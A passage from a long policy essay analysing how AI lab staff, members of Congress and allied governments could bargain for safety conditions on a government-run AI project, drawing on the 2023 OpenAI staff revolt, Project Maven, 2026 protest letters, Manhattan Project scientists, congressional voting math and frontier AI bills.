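The most successful threat so far worked in less than two days. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Monday, staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The letter began with about 500 signatures and had more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board gave way late on Tuesday, though one of the directors who had fired Altman kept his seat.

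Microsoft's standing offer gave the OpenAI staff much of their leverage. Microsoft had assured the signers that it had positions for all of them, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They could leave without giving up a salary or frontier research, so the board had little reason to think they were bluffing. Investors also wanted Altman back, since they could have lost everything if the staff left. Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition. The case shows how much leverage staff can have when investors and a rival employer both support them, but a demand for a pause would seldom have that support.

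The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is also an uncomfortable precedent for anyone interested in safety. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns. Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, the staff used their leverage to remove people who had exercised oversight. A workforce asks for what most of its members want, and most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back.

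A state project would be harder to threaten in this way, because a government in the board's position could tell Microsoft not to make the offer.

### Project Maven and the pledges it won

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and several resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It also published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

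The protesters changed their employer's policy but not the government's. Palantir took over the work on Maven, and the military later used Claude through that system.

Google removed its pledge from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). No one outside Google could enforce the pledge, so staff could protect it only by threatening to leave again, and by then they had less leverage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Layoffs across the industry had also made people more cautious. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government (Lovely, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*).

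DeepMind's founders had obtained stronger terms when they sold their company to Google in 2014. They turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, and Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI it built. Lovely recounts that the ethics board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away, Google gave them and their staff more money and shares, and they stayed. This is close to Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because after the sale the founders could no longer choose between buyers and could only complain to the one that owned them.

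The Maven protest had one lasting effect. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven in 2018, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. A past refusal may make a government hesitate to rely on a company again, but the government may also write the next contract so that a refusal has less effect.

### The letters and resignations of 2026

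As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached in February, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided." It urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). More than 200 people had signed by 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), and the number later reached nearly 900.

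OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that same day. After staff protested and some customers boycotted the company, Altman apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought the contract gave some guarantee against certain domestic surveillance uses, though OpenAI had published only part of the text. If staff pressure produced or strengthened that guarantee, it was the year's most concrete gain.

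Google's staff had less success. Turner organized a petition with about 250 signatures to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner hoped he would threaten to resign. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to some officials' doubts about Google, but there is no public evidence that he threatened to resign. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sent Turner's 25 pages to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them.

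In late April, more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work. Google still signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose." It accepted that it had no veto and promised to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked. The contract discourages using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

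Turner was probably right about Dean's value. When Dean and three colleagues left in the summer to launch a startup, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them. They had leverage, but as far as anyone outside Google can tell, nobody used it to influence the contract.

In May, staff at DeepMind's British offices asked Google to recognize two unions and gave it ten working days to reply. They wanted a commitment not to build technology whose main purpose is to harm people, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* quotes a spokesperson who denied that any vote to unionize had taken place. The organizers were also considering "research strikes," in which staff would keep making minor updates but hold back important improvements. Strikers would sacrifice much less than if they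 resigned. But managers who cannot detect a strike do not know what they would gain by settling it, which makes it a weaker bargaining tool.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the year's largest statement, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, and Willison later counted 1,324. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so many of them were very hard to replace. But they set no deadline, made no threats, and gave no way to tell whether the government had done what they asked. Almost a quarter of the original signers were anonymous, according to a copy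 of the list by akrolsmir (2026), and an anonymous person cannot credibly threaten to resign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which suggests that it did not worry them much.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had a more visible effect. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Researchers had left with similar warnings before. This time, senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes.

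Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk called on the industry to slow down. Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this to his view of AI as a contest with China. Coxon may have helped change what the chief executives said in public, although a summer of alarming incidents had also contributed. His departure was a warning rather than an attempt to bargain, because he had not named any terms on which he would stay.

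More people left Google over its military work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Liguori told the BBC she may not, in principle, criticize Google for the rest of her life. Such terms weaken a resignation, because much of its value comes from what the person can say afterwards. None of these departures is known to have changed Google's contract.

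### The scientists of the Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had the most influence before they joined the project and after the war ended. In early 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory and its scientists commissioned officers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was willing, but two physicists he badly wanted, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected because they thought military rank would get in the way of scientific argument. They could easily say no because both already had important war work on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

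Oppenheimer warned Washington that he could not recruit the people he needed on the Army's terms. Groves and James Conant, a senior science administrator, then promised in a letter that the laboratory would remain civilian during its experimental stage and that nobody would have to become an officer before January 1944. Bacher accepted a job but stated in writing that his acceptance would serve as his resignation the day the laboratory became military, which it never did. Rabi kept his post at MIT and came as a consultant.

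When James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, joined the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory in 1942, he asked to be allowed to give his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level of government if the United States got the bomb first. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, agreed.

Once the work was under way, individuals could do much less. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left in December. The project lost one physicist among hundreds. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they did not hear an argument that might have persuaded some of them.

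In June 1945, Franck used the promise he had been given, which entitled him only to a hearing. He and six colleagues wrote a report urging the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to international observers and predicted an arms race if the United States struck first. Franck took the report to Washington, but a few days later the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

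Leo Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public surrender terms. The final version was dated 17 July 1945, one day after the first successful test in New Mexico. The petition went through Army channels, and Truman probably never saw it. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the work by then, so the signers could not have delayed the bomb by resigning.

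The scientists' position improved within three months because the government needed a new law. The Army had built its laboratories and factories under wartime authority, which could not support them indefinitely. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted by War Department lawyers, that would have created a powerful part-time commission. Serving military officers could have sat on it, and people who broke its security rules would have faced long prison terms. May's committee closed its hearings after one day.

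Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence at first endorsed the bill, but younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it. They soon joined these into a federation and went to Washington to explain atomic energy to legislators and reporters. May reopened the hearings, Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave control to five civilian commissioners.

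The scientists had help winning civilian control from McMahon, who wanted to lead on the issue, and from the many voters who disliked the idea of generals controlling a new source of energy. They lost on secrecy, since the final act kept severe penalties and cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. The United States still built many more bombs under civilian control.

Still, the scientists had been powerless in July and had real influence by the end of the year. In July, the decision belonged to a few officials who already had everything they needed from Chicago. In the autumn, hundreds of legislators had to vote on a subject very few of them understood, and the people who could explain it were suddenly famous. An official history published in August had made it possible to discuss the project in public. The government still wanted scientists to work on atomic energy, but many of the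 best were leaving Los Alamos for universities.

AI researchers would get a similar second chance if a consolidation required legislation. But if officials built up control through contracts, export letters and classified agreements, there might be no bill to contest.

### How quickly a government could replace them

The staff's leverage depends on how long the state would take to replace them. In one version of the running example, the state loses 2.5 for each month without a substitute, and the staff capture half the total. The staff can then obtain the pause rule only if finding replacements takes at least four months, and a binding board only if it takes at least eight.

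Rival job offers make a threat to leave believable, but they also show how easily an employer can hire from its competitors, which weakens the threat. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, according to Fortune. A government project could likewise recruit from every lab, at least until it had absorbed them all. Large pay packages also keep people from leaving, as the DeepMind founders found in 2017.

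Security clearances probably make staff slower to replace at first, because a newcomer may wait months for one and many of the best researchers are foreign citizens. But officials decide who gets a clearance and could choose people they expect to be cooperative, and after a year or two the project would have cleared replacements available. The export order of June 2026, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, showed how abruptly the government can separate researchers from their work.

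AI that does research could shorten replacement time more than either. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Lovely argues that AI workers are near the peak of their power, because a company that fully automates research can replace its most expensive employees with computer chips.

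Neither figure measures how well Anthropic would manage if its researchers left. The first counts code contributions, but a person may spend an hour writing a few lines that determine whether a training run succeeds. It also leaves out deciding what to build and recognizing when a result is wrong. The second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude did the work under human supervision. An AI system that leads a quarter of the work under those conditions might not be able to lead it unsupervised.

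Partial automation might even increase the leverage of the people who remain. If one engineer directs work that once needed ten, all of that work stops when she leaves, unless a colleague or the AI can take over directing it. Her leverage would fall sharply once AI could direct the work too, and the speed of change between February and August suggests that this may not take years.

Automation would also undercut the leverage staff have over a government, which rests on the fact that officials can seize property but not researchers' labor. Once a model can do most of the research needed to build its successor, a government that seizes the weights and chips also gains much of the capacity to do that research.

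### Leaving or staying

One objection to resigning on principle is that the least cautious people remain. This would matter a great deal in a government project like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, where any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run. That rule would protect nobody if everyone willing to use it had left. The project would also lose the people most likely to tell an inspector about a vague suspicion.

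Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, made the opposite case on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He was therefore recruiting as well as advising, though this does not make his argument wrong.

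Experience at the labs partly supports him. Turner stayed for months, used every internal channel he could find, and got nothing into the contract. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of it safe. People who stay with that attitude have no leverage, because their managers know they will not leave.

The atomic scientists' history offers less support for leaving. The scientists who campaigned in 1945 had an audience largely because they had stayed and built the bomb. Rotblat's departure had no effect on wartime policy, but he had agreed to keep silent. Someone who leaves an AI lab today can usually still speak publicly, though this would be much harder once the work became classified.

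Whether resigning helps probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who resigns stops making the lab's models more capable, but a safety researcher's resignation may remove a safeguard, and Bengio's appeal is aimed mostly at safety researchers. Their departure does the least harm if they continue the same work outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). A state that wanted an outside review would need people like him.

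The objection is also weaker against a conditional threat, because people who threaten to leave unless they get a safety condition will stay if they get it. But if they are refused, some of them have to leave, or nobody will believe the next threat. A group therefore cannot have this leverage without risking the loss of its most cautious members.

Bacher's 1943 arrangement comes closest to reconciling the two sides. A researcher joining a government AI project could accept the post and, on the same day, submit a letter of resignation that takes effect if the project abolishes its outside review or ignores a required pause. Officials would keep a careful researcher as long as they honored those conditions. Twenty such letters from people the project could not replace within a few months would carry more leverage than a thousand signatures on a statement.

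## What members of Congress can demand

A president can veto a law that limits a government project, so legislators have leverage mainly when the president needs something from them. Merging the labs into one project would probably take several kinds of help that only Congress can give.

### When a president needs votes

A president would probably need a new statute to seize a lab or to make licensing compulsory. Officials can manage without one as long as companies do what they ask. If a lab refuses and wins in court, the president may then ask Congress for a statute, and legislators can add their own terms to it.

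Money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, though agencies can move some of it around afterwards. In recent years Congress has let the Pentagon shift roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year between accounts to meet unforeseen needs, but not for anything Congress has refused to fund. That amount might cover a testing center or some rented computing power, but it would not buy a frontier lab.

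Senior appointments need the Senate's consent, and from January the Democrats who control it can block a nominee without help from the House. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson cites an expert who thinks the Senate may consider almost none of President Trump's nominees over the next two years. Presidents can avoid the need for consent by using officials who already have other jobs, as Trump did when he put four of them in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, or by naming acting officials, who can fill many vacancies for 210 days or more. Blocking appointments may also fail to win concessions. In 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months because the Pentagon was paying travel costs for troops who sought abortions, but he gave up without getting the policy changed.

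Companies working on a state project might also want protection from lawsuits. In the 1950s, manufacturers were unwilling to build nuclear power reactors without it, since private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover per reactor and a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in damage. Senator Clinton Anderson, who helped write the law that gave them this protection, was angry with the Atomic Energy Commission because in 1956 it had approved a reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts and had kept their report from the public.

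The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability. It also made the advisers a permanent committee, required them to review every power reactor application and publish their findings, and mandated public hearings. The commission had opposed these terms, but it badly wanted the liability cap. The condition was fairly mild, since the committee could only advise, but it has lasted. When Trump ordered cuts to the committee in May 2025, he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce it to the minimum the law requires.

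An AI lab may depend less on Congress for such protection. A 1958 law lets the president, without a new vote in Congress, promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous defense work.

Finally, a president needs votes in Congress to renew powers that expire, as the Defense Production Act's main provisions will on 11 December. In April 2024, 19 House Republicans joined Democrats to block a bill renewing Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages through American companies without individual warrants. Republican leaders then cut the renewal from five years to two. A proposal to require a warrant before officials searched those messages for information about Americans failed on a 212–212 tie.

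### Whose vote decides

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel offered a simple way to find the decisive legislator. Applied to a government AI project, his method lines up the senators from those who want the strictest limits to those who want none, and assumes that each votes for whichever outcome is closer to their own view. Opponents of a bill can prolong debate (a filibuster), and ending debate normally takes 60 votes. A bill that loosens the limits therefore needs the 60th senator, counting from the lax end. If the president would veto any new limits, a bill that tightens them needs the 67th senator, counting from the strict end. A law that falls between those two senators' positions, a range Krehbiel called the gridlock interval, will stay as it is.

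Congress's leverage therefore depends largely on what happens if it does nothing. If the president lacks a power, inaction hurts the president, so legislators can set terms for granting it. If officials already have the power, or act as though they do, inaction suits them, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to impose limits over a veto.

The November 2026 elections changed which members hold the decisive votes. From 3 January 2027, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, counting two independents. In the House they have won 260 seats to the Republicans' 173, with two races still uncalled (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The table leaves out the two uncalled seats and assumes that everyone votes, that each party starts out united, and that Republicans support the president.

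| Measure | Votes needed | Votes to start with | Votes needed from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI powers that the president wants | 60 senators, 218 representatives | 44 and 173 Republicans | 16 and 45 Democrats |
| A Cabinet nominee | 50 senators and the vice president | 44 Republicans | 6 Democrats |
| Limits that Democrats want and the president accepts | 60 senators, 218 representatives | 56 and 260 Democrats | 4 Republican senators |
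| The same limits over a veto | 67 senators, 290 representatives | 56 and 260 Democrats | 11 and 30 Republicans |

Suppose the president wants a law to merge the labs and needs the votes of 16 Democratic senators. Five would vote for it without conditions, eight more would require an internal audit team, and the other 43 would insist on a board that can forbid training runs. A bill with only the audit team would get 13 Democratic votes, so the president would have to accept the board. But if three of the 43 would settle for an audit team, the president would no longer need to offer the board, even though 40 Democrats would still want it.

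Senators who want a strong condition thus have the same problem as labs, because someone else may ask for less in return. Unlike the labs, they can agree to vote together without worrying about antitrust law. Such agreements matter more with the larger majority, since Democrats can lose five senators and still win a simple majority. Casey Burgat, a former congressional researcher, told Stevenson that influence would move "from individual holdouts to groups of them."

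Krehbiel's model leaves out party leaders and committee chairs, who decide what comes to a vote. Other political scientists, including Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, think this control matters more than the pivotal voter. The record on AI in 2026 supports their view. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

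From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the schedule. Their leaders could refuse to bring up the merger bill in the example unless it included the board, even if 16 Democratic senators were ready to vote for something weaker. The chairs can also issue subpoenas without the president's approval, which would help them learn how far a project had progressed before they set their conditions.

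Overriding a veto is much harder, but Philip Wallach, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that the necessary coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, particularly for bills that return power from the president to Congress. A bill limiting a president's own AI project would be one of these.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving money from a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure.

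Republicans had 53 seats, so four of them could remove the clause if every Democrat voted with them. Hawley wanted it removed, and Susan Collins of Maine backed an amendment to do so. The most important objection came from Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She also wanted Congress to protect children online before it overrode state laws.

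On 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise. The ban would last five years, and states could still enforce laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. But those laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics warned that companies would use that phrase to challenge the laws the compromise was meant to save. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise the next day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole clause. Early on 1 July, the Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1.

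The vote makes the ban look less popular among senators than it was. After Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz expected to lose, and he voted with the winners. The opponents also had an easy task because they only had to remove a clause, and Trump and the Republican leaders wanted the rest of the bill far more than that clause. A safety condition on a government project would be harder to win because its supporters would have to add something that the president may strongly dislike.

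After an attempt to attach a similar ban to the defense bill failed in late 2025, Trump pursued the same aim without Congress. He couldn't repeal state AI laws by executive order, but the order he signed that December could make them more expensive to keep. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

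### Ways around a vote

Legislators cannot bargain over a project if they do not know they are funding it. The Army paid for the Manhattan Project partly from broad budget headings such as "Expediting Production," which did not mention a bomb. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste began asking about the huge plant at Hanford, in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry.

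By early 1944 the Army needed far more money and feared awkward questions. On 18 February, Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told three House leaders about the bomb. In June they told four senators. The leaders got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war.

The seven leaders could have delayed the project, but there is no record that they asked for any condition in return. They had just learned of a weapon that Germany might build first, and secrecy prevented them from consulting anyone who could have suggested what to ask for. Early in 1945, Representative Albert Engel threatened to question the spending in the House. The War Department persuaded him to keep quiet and later took him and four colleagues on a tour of the plants at Oak Ridge.

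Congress can also lose track of a program it has tried to stop. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up Total Information Awareness to look for terrorists by searching enormous collections of records, possibly including Americans' travel, purchases and medical files. In early 2003, Senator Ron Wyden added a provision to a spending law that would cut off the program's funding unless officials explained it in a report within 90 days. The provision also barred them from using the program on Americans without Congress's approval. The report did not satisfy Congress, which ended the program's funding that September.

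The law that ended the Total Information Awareness program made an exception for certain foreign intelligence tools, described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that major parts of the program had moved, under new code names, to a research group at the National Security Agency's headquarters, and that research on protecting people's privacy had stopped. Congress had cut off only one named program, so officials could continue much of the work elsewhere. A rule for AI would be harder to escape if it applied to any training run above a given size, whichever agency paid.

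Classified annexes still direct a large amount of spending. Any member may ask to read some of them, but few have staff cleared to interpret them. For the most sensitive Pentagon programs, officials may brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. Those members could still ask for conditions, but they could not threaten to explain the dispute in public.

A president can also get around Congress's spending limits openly, by moving money between accounts. In 2019, Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for a border wall, much less than he wanted. He declared an emergency and took about $6 billion more from military accounts. Part of it came through a transfer power that can't legally be used for anything Congress has refused to fund. The Supreme Court let him keep spending that part during a lawsuit. Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution,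 and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short of the required two-thirds.

The government can also avoid a vote by using private money or money that Congress approved for something else. It bought its stake in Intel largely with grant money from a 2022 law. Private companies already pay for most American AI data centers, so a government that directs their use needs much less from Congress than Groves did. Frontier data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, but officials don't have to hide one that a company owns.

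### The bills of December 2026

Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI are before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what a developer would have to do first.

| Proposal | What it would make conditional | Sponsors |
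|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards, though the regulator could block a dangerous model | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, which would need approval | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Use inside or outside the company, after government testing against government standards | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |

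The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause rule. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." The center could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. But most of the bill's other requirements would start only 18 months after enactment. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, long after the deadline in the earlier example for securing even an internal audit team.

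The sponsors wrote all three for companies, and probably none of them would fully bind a government-run project. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That definition would probably include a contractor. A federal laboratory that sells nothing could argue that it isn't operating in commerce, and courts often assume that general words in a law don't apply to the government.

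That version also reserved its stronger duties, such as a yearly outside audit, for larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, gives the threshold as $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A government lab with no revenue would fall below that threshold however much it spent. The MONITOR Act has a different gap, because a state project might never release its models. The SAFE AI Act would test models before internal use, which is when a secret project would be most dangerous, but it would place the evaluators inside companies.

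Legislators could fix the wording by naming federal agencies and their contractors, but they would still need an enforcer other than the Commerce secretary. The president can fire the secretary and is unlikely to let a Cabinet member halt a project the president wants.

The MONITOR Act could still give Congress something to bargain with. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the administration's current licensing approach into law. The Act would therefore give officials a power they need. Congress could ask for independent oversight of the government's own models in return, but it would lose this opportunity if it granted the power first.

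Sponsors have already made one such trade. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI. He persuaded Trahan, who worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. Their June draft combined safety duties for companies with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the override a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

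They narrowed the override in July, when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan dropped the override from her revised bill after the election. She is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new bill. With 260 Democrats in the next House, she may no longer need his support there. She will need at least four Republicans in the Senate, and dropping the override may make their votes harder to win.

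None of the three has anything like that support yet. Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Just before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals," according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Sarah Binder, who studies congressional gridlock, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the center. If she is right, a bill moderate enough to pass the Senate might also come close to surviving a veto.

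### The defense bill and local spending

Supporters of a safety condition have a better chance if they attach it to a bill the president wants. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, and has used recent ones to make AI policy. The act signed in December 2024 states that AI should not weaken the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision applies to the government itself, but it is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. The act signed a year later set up a Pentagon committee to study artificial general intelligence and how the department should govern it. The committee's work could lead to a safety condition, but its officials answer to the defense secretary.

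Even legislators with a decisive vote may prefer to use it for something other than safety conditions. In July 2025, Senator Lisa Murkowski's vote was essential to the 51 to 50 passage of the bill that had earlier carried the ban on state AI laws. She obtained special treatment for Alaska on food aid and a larger tax deduction for whaling captains. A national AI project would offer legislators far more, since it would need data centers, power plants and laboratories. A senator whose state won one of them would have a reason to oppose a pause.

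However, legislators may value safety more than they used to. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A legislator can also ask for both safety conditions and benefits for their state. In December 2009, Democrats needed all 60 senators in their coalition to pass their health care law, and Senator Ben Nelson held out until the end. He got extra Medicaid money for Nebraska and new restrictions on how insurance plans could pay for abortions. Congress repealed the Nebraska money three months later, after widespread ridicule, but kept the restrictions.

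Must-pass bills can give a small group of members bargaining power for a few days or weeks. Until January, Republicans have 53 senators and need seven Democrats to end debate on a spending bill. Government funding runs out on 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Congress With Oversight Power and a 60-Vote Hurdle* (2026). From January, the president will need Democratic votes for every spending bill.

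But refusing to pass such a law also hurts the people who refuse. In the autumn of 2025, Senate Democrats blocked government funding for 43 days to try to extend health insurance subsidies. To keep paying the troops, the administration used about $8 billion in unspent research money and accepted a private gift of $130 million. Eight members of the Democratic caucus eventually voted to reopen the government in return for a promised Senate vote on the subsidies, which they lost in December.

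## What allied governments can demand

Allied governments have to bargain with what they can supply. Britain won a promise this way in August 1943, when President Roosevelt agreed in a secret document that the United States would not use an atomic bomb against any other country without British consent. Britain gave up the promise less than five years later.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain led atomic bomb research at first. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed tons. A government committee code-named MAUD concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft of the British findings reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, that July, just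 after he had received a disappointing report from American scientists.

Britain gave away much of this knowledge. In autumn 1940, the scientist Henry Tizard led a mission to Washington with instructions to tell the Americans everything Britain was doing in science. Churchill had wanted "something very definite in return" (Lee 2022, *Crucial?*), but Britain was in danger of losing the war and needed American goodwill.

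Britain's best moment to bargain came in October 1941, when Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their atomic work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and then said coolly that he and his advisers were considering the matter. Lee counts this response among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the United States, because Britain might have had a nearly equal partnership.

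After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, enormous sums became available for American research, and British scientists who visited in early 1942 found the Americans already ahead. In June, Churchill proposed that the two countries pool everything and work as equals. Roosevelt seemed to agree, but nobody wrote the agreement down. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that the Americans in charge of the project could therefore be unaware of the agreement or pretend to be.

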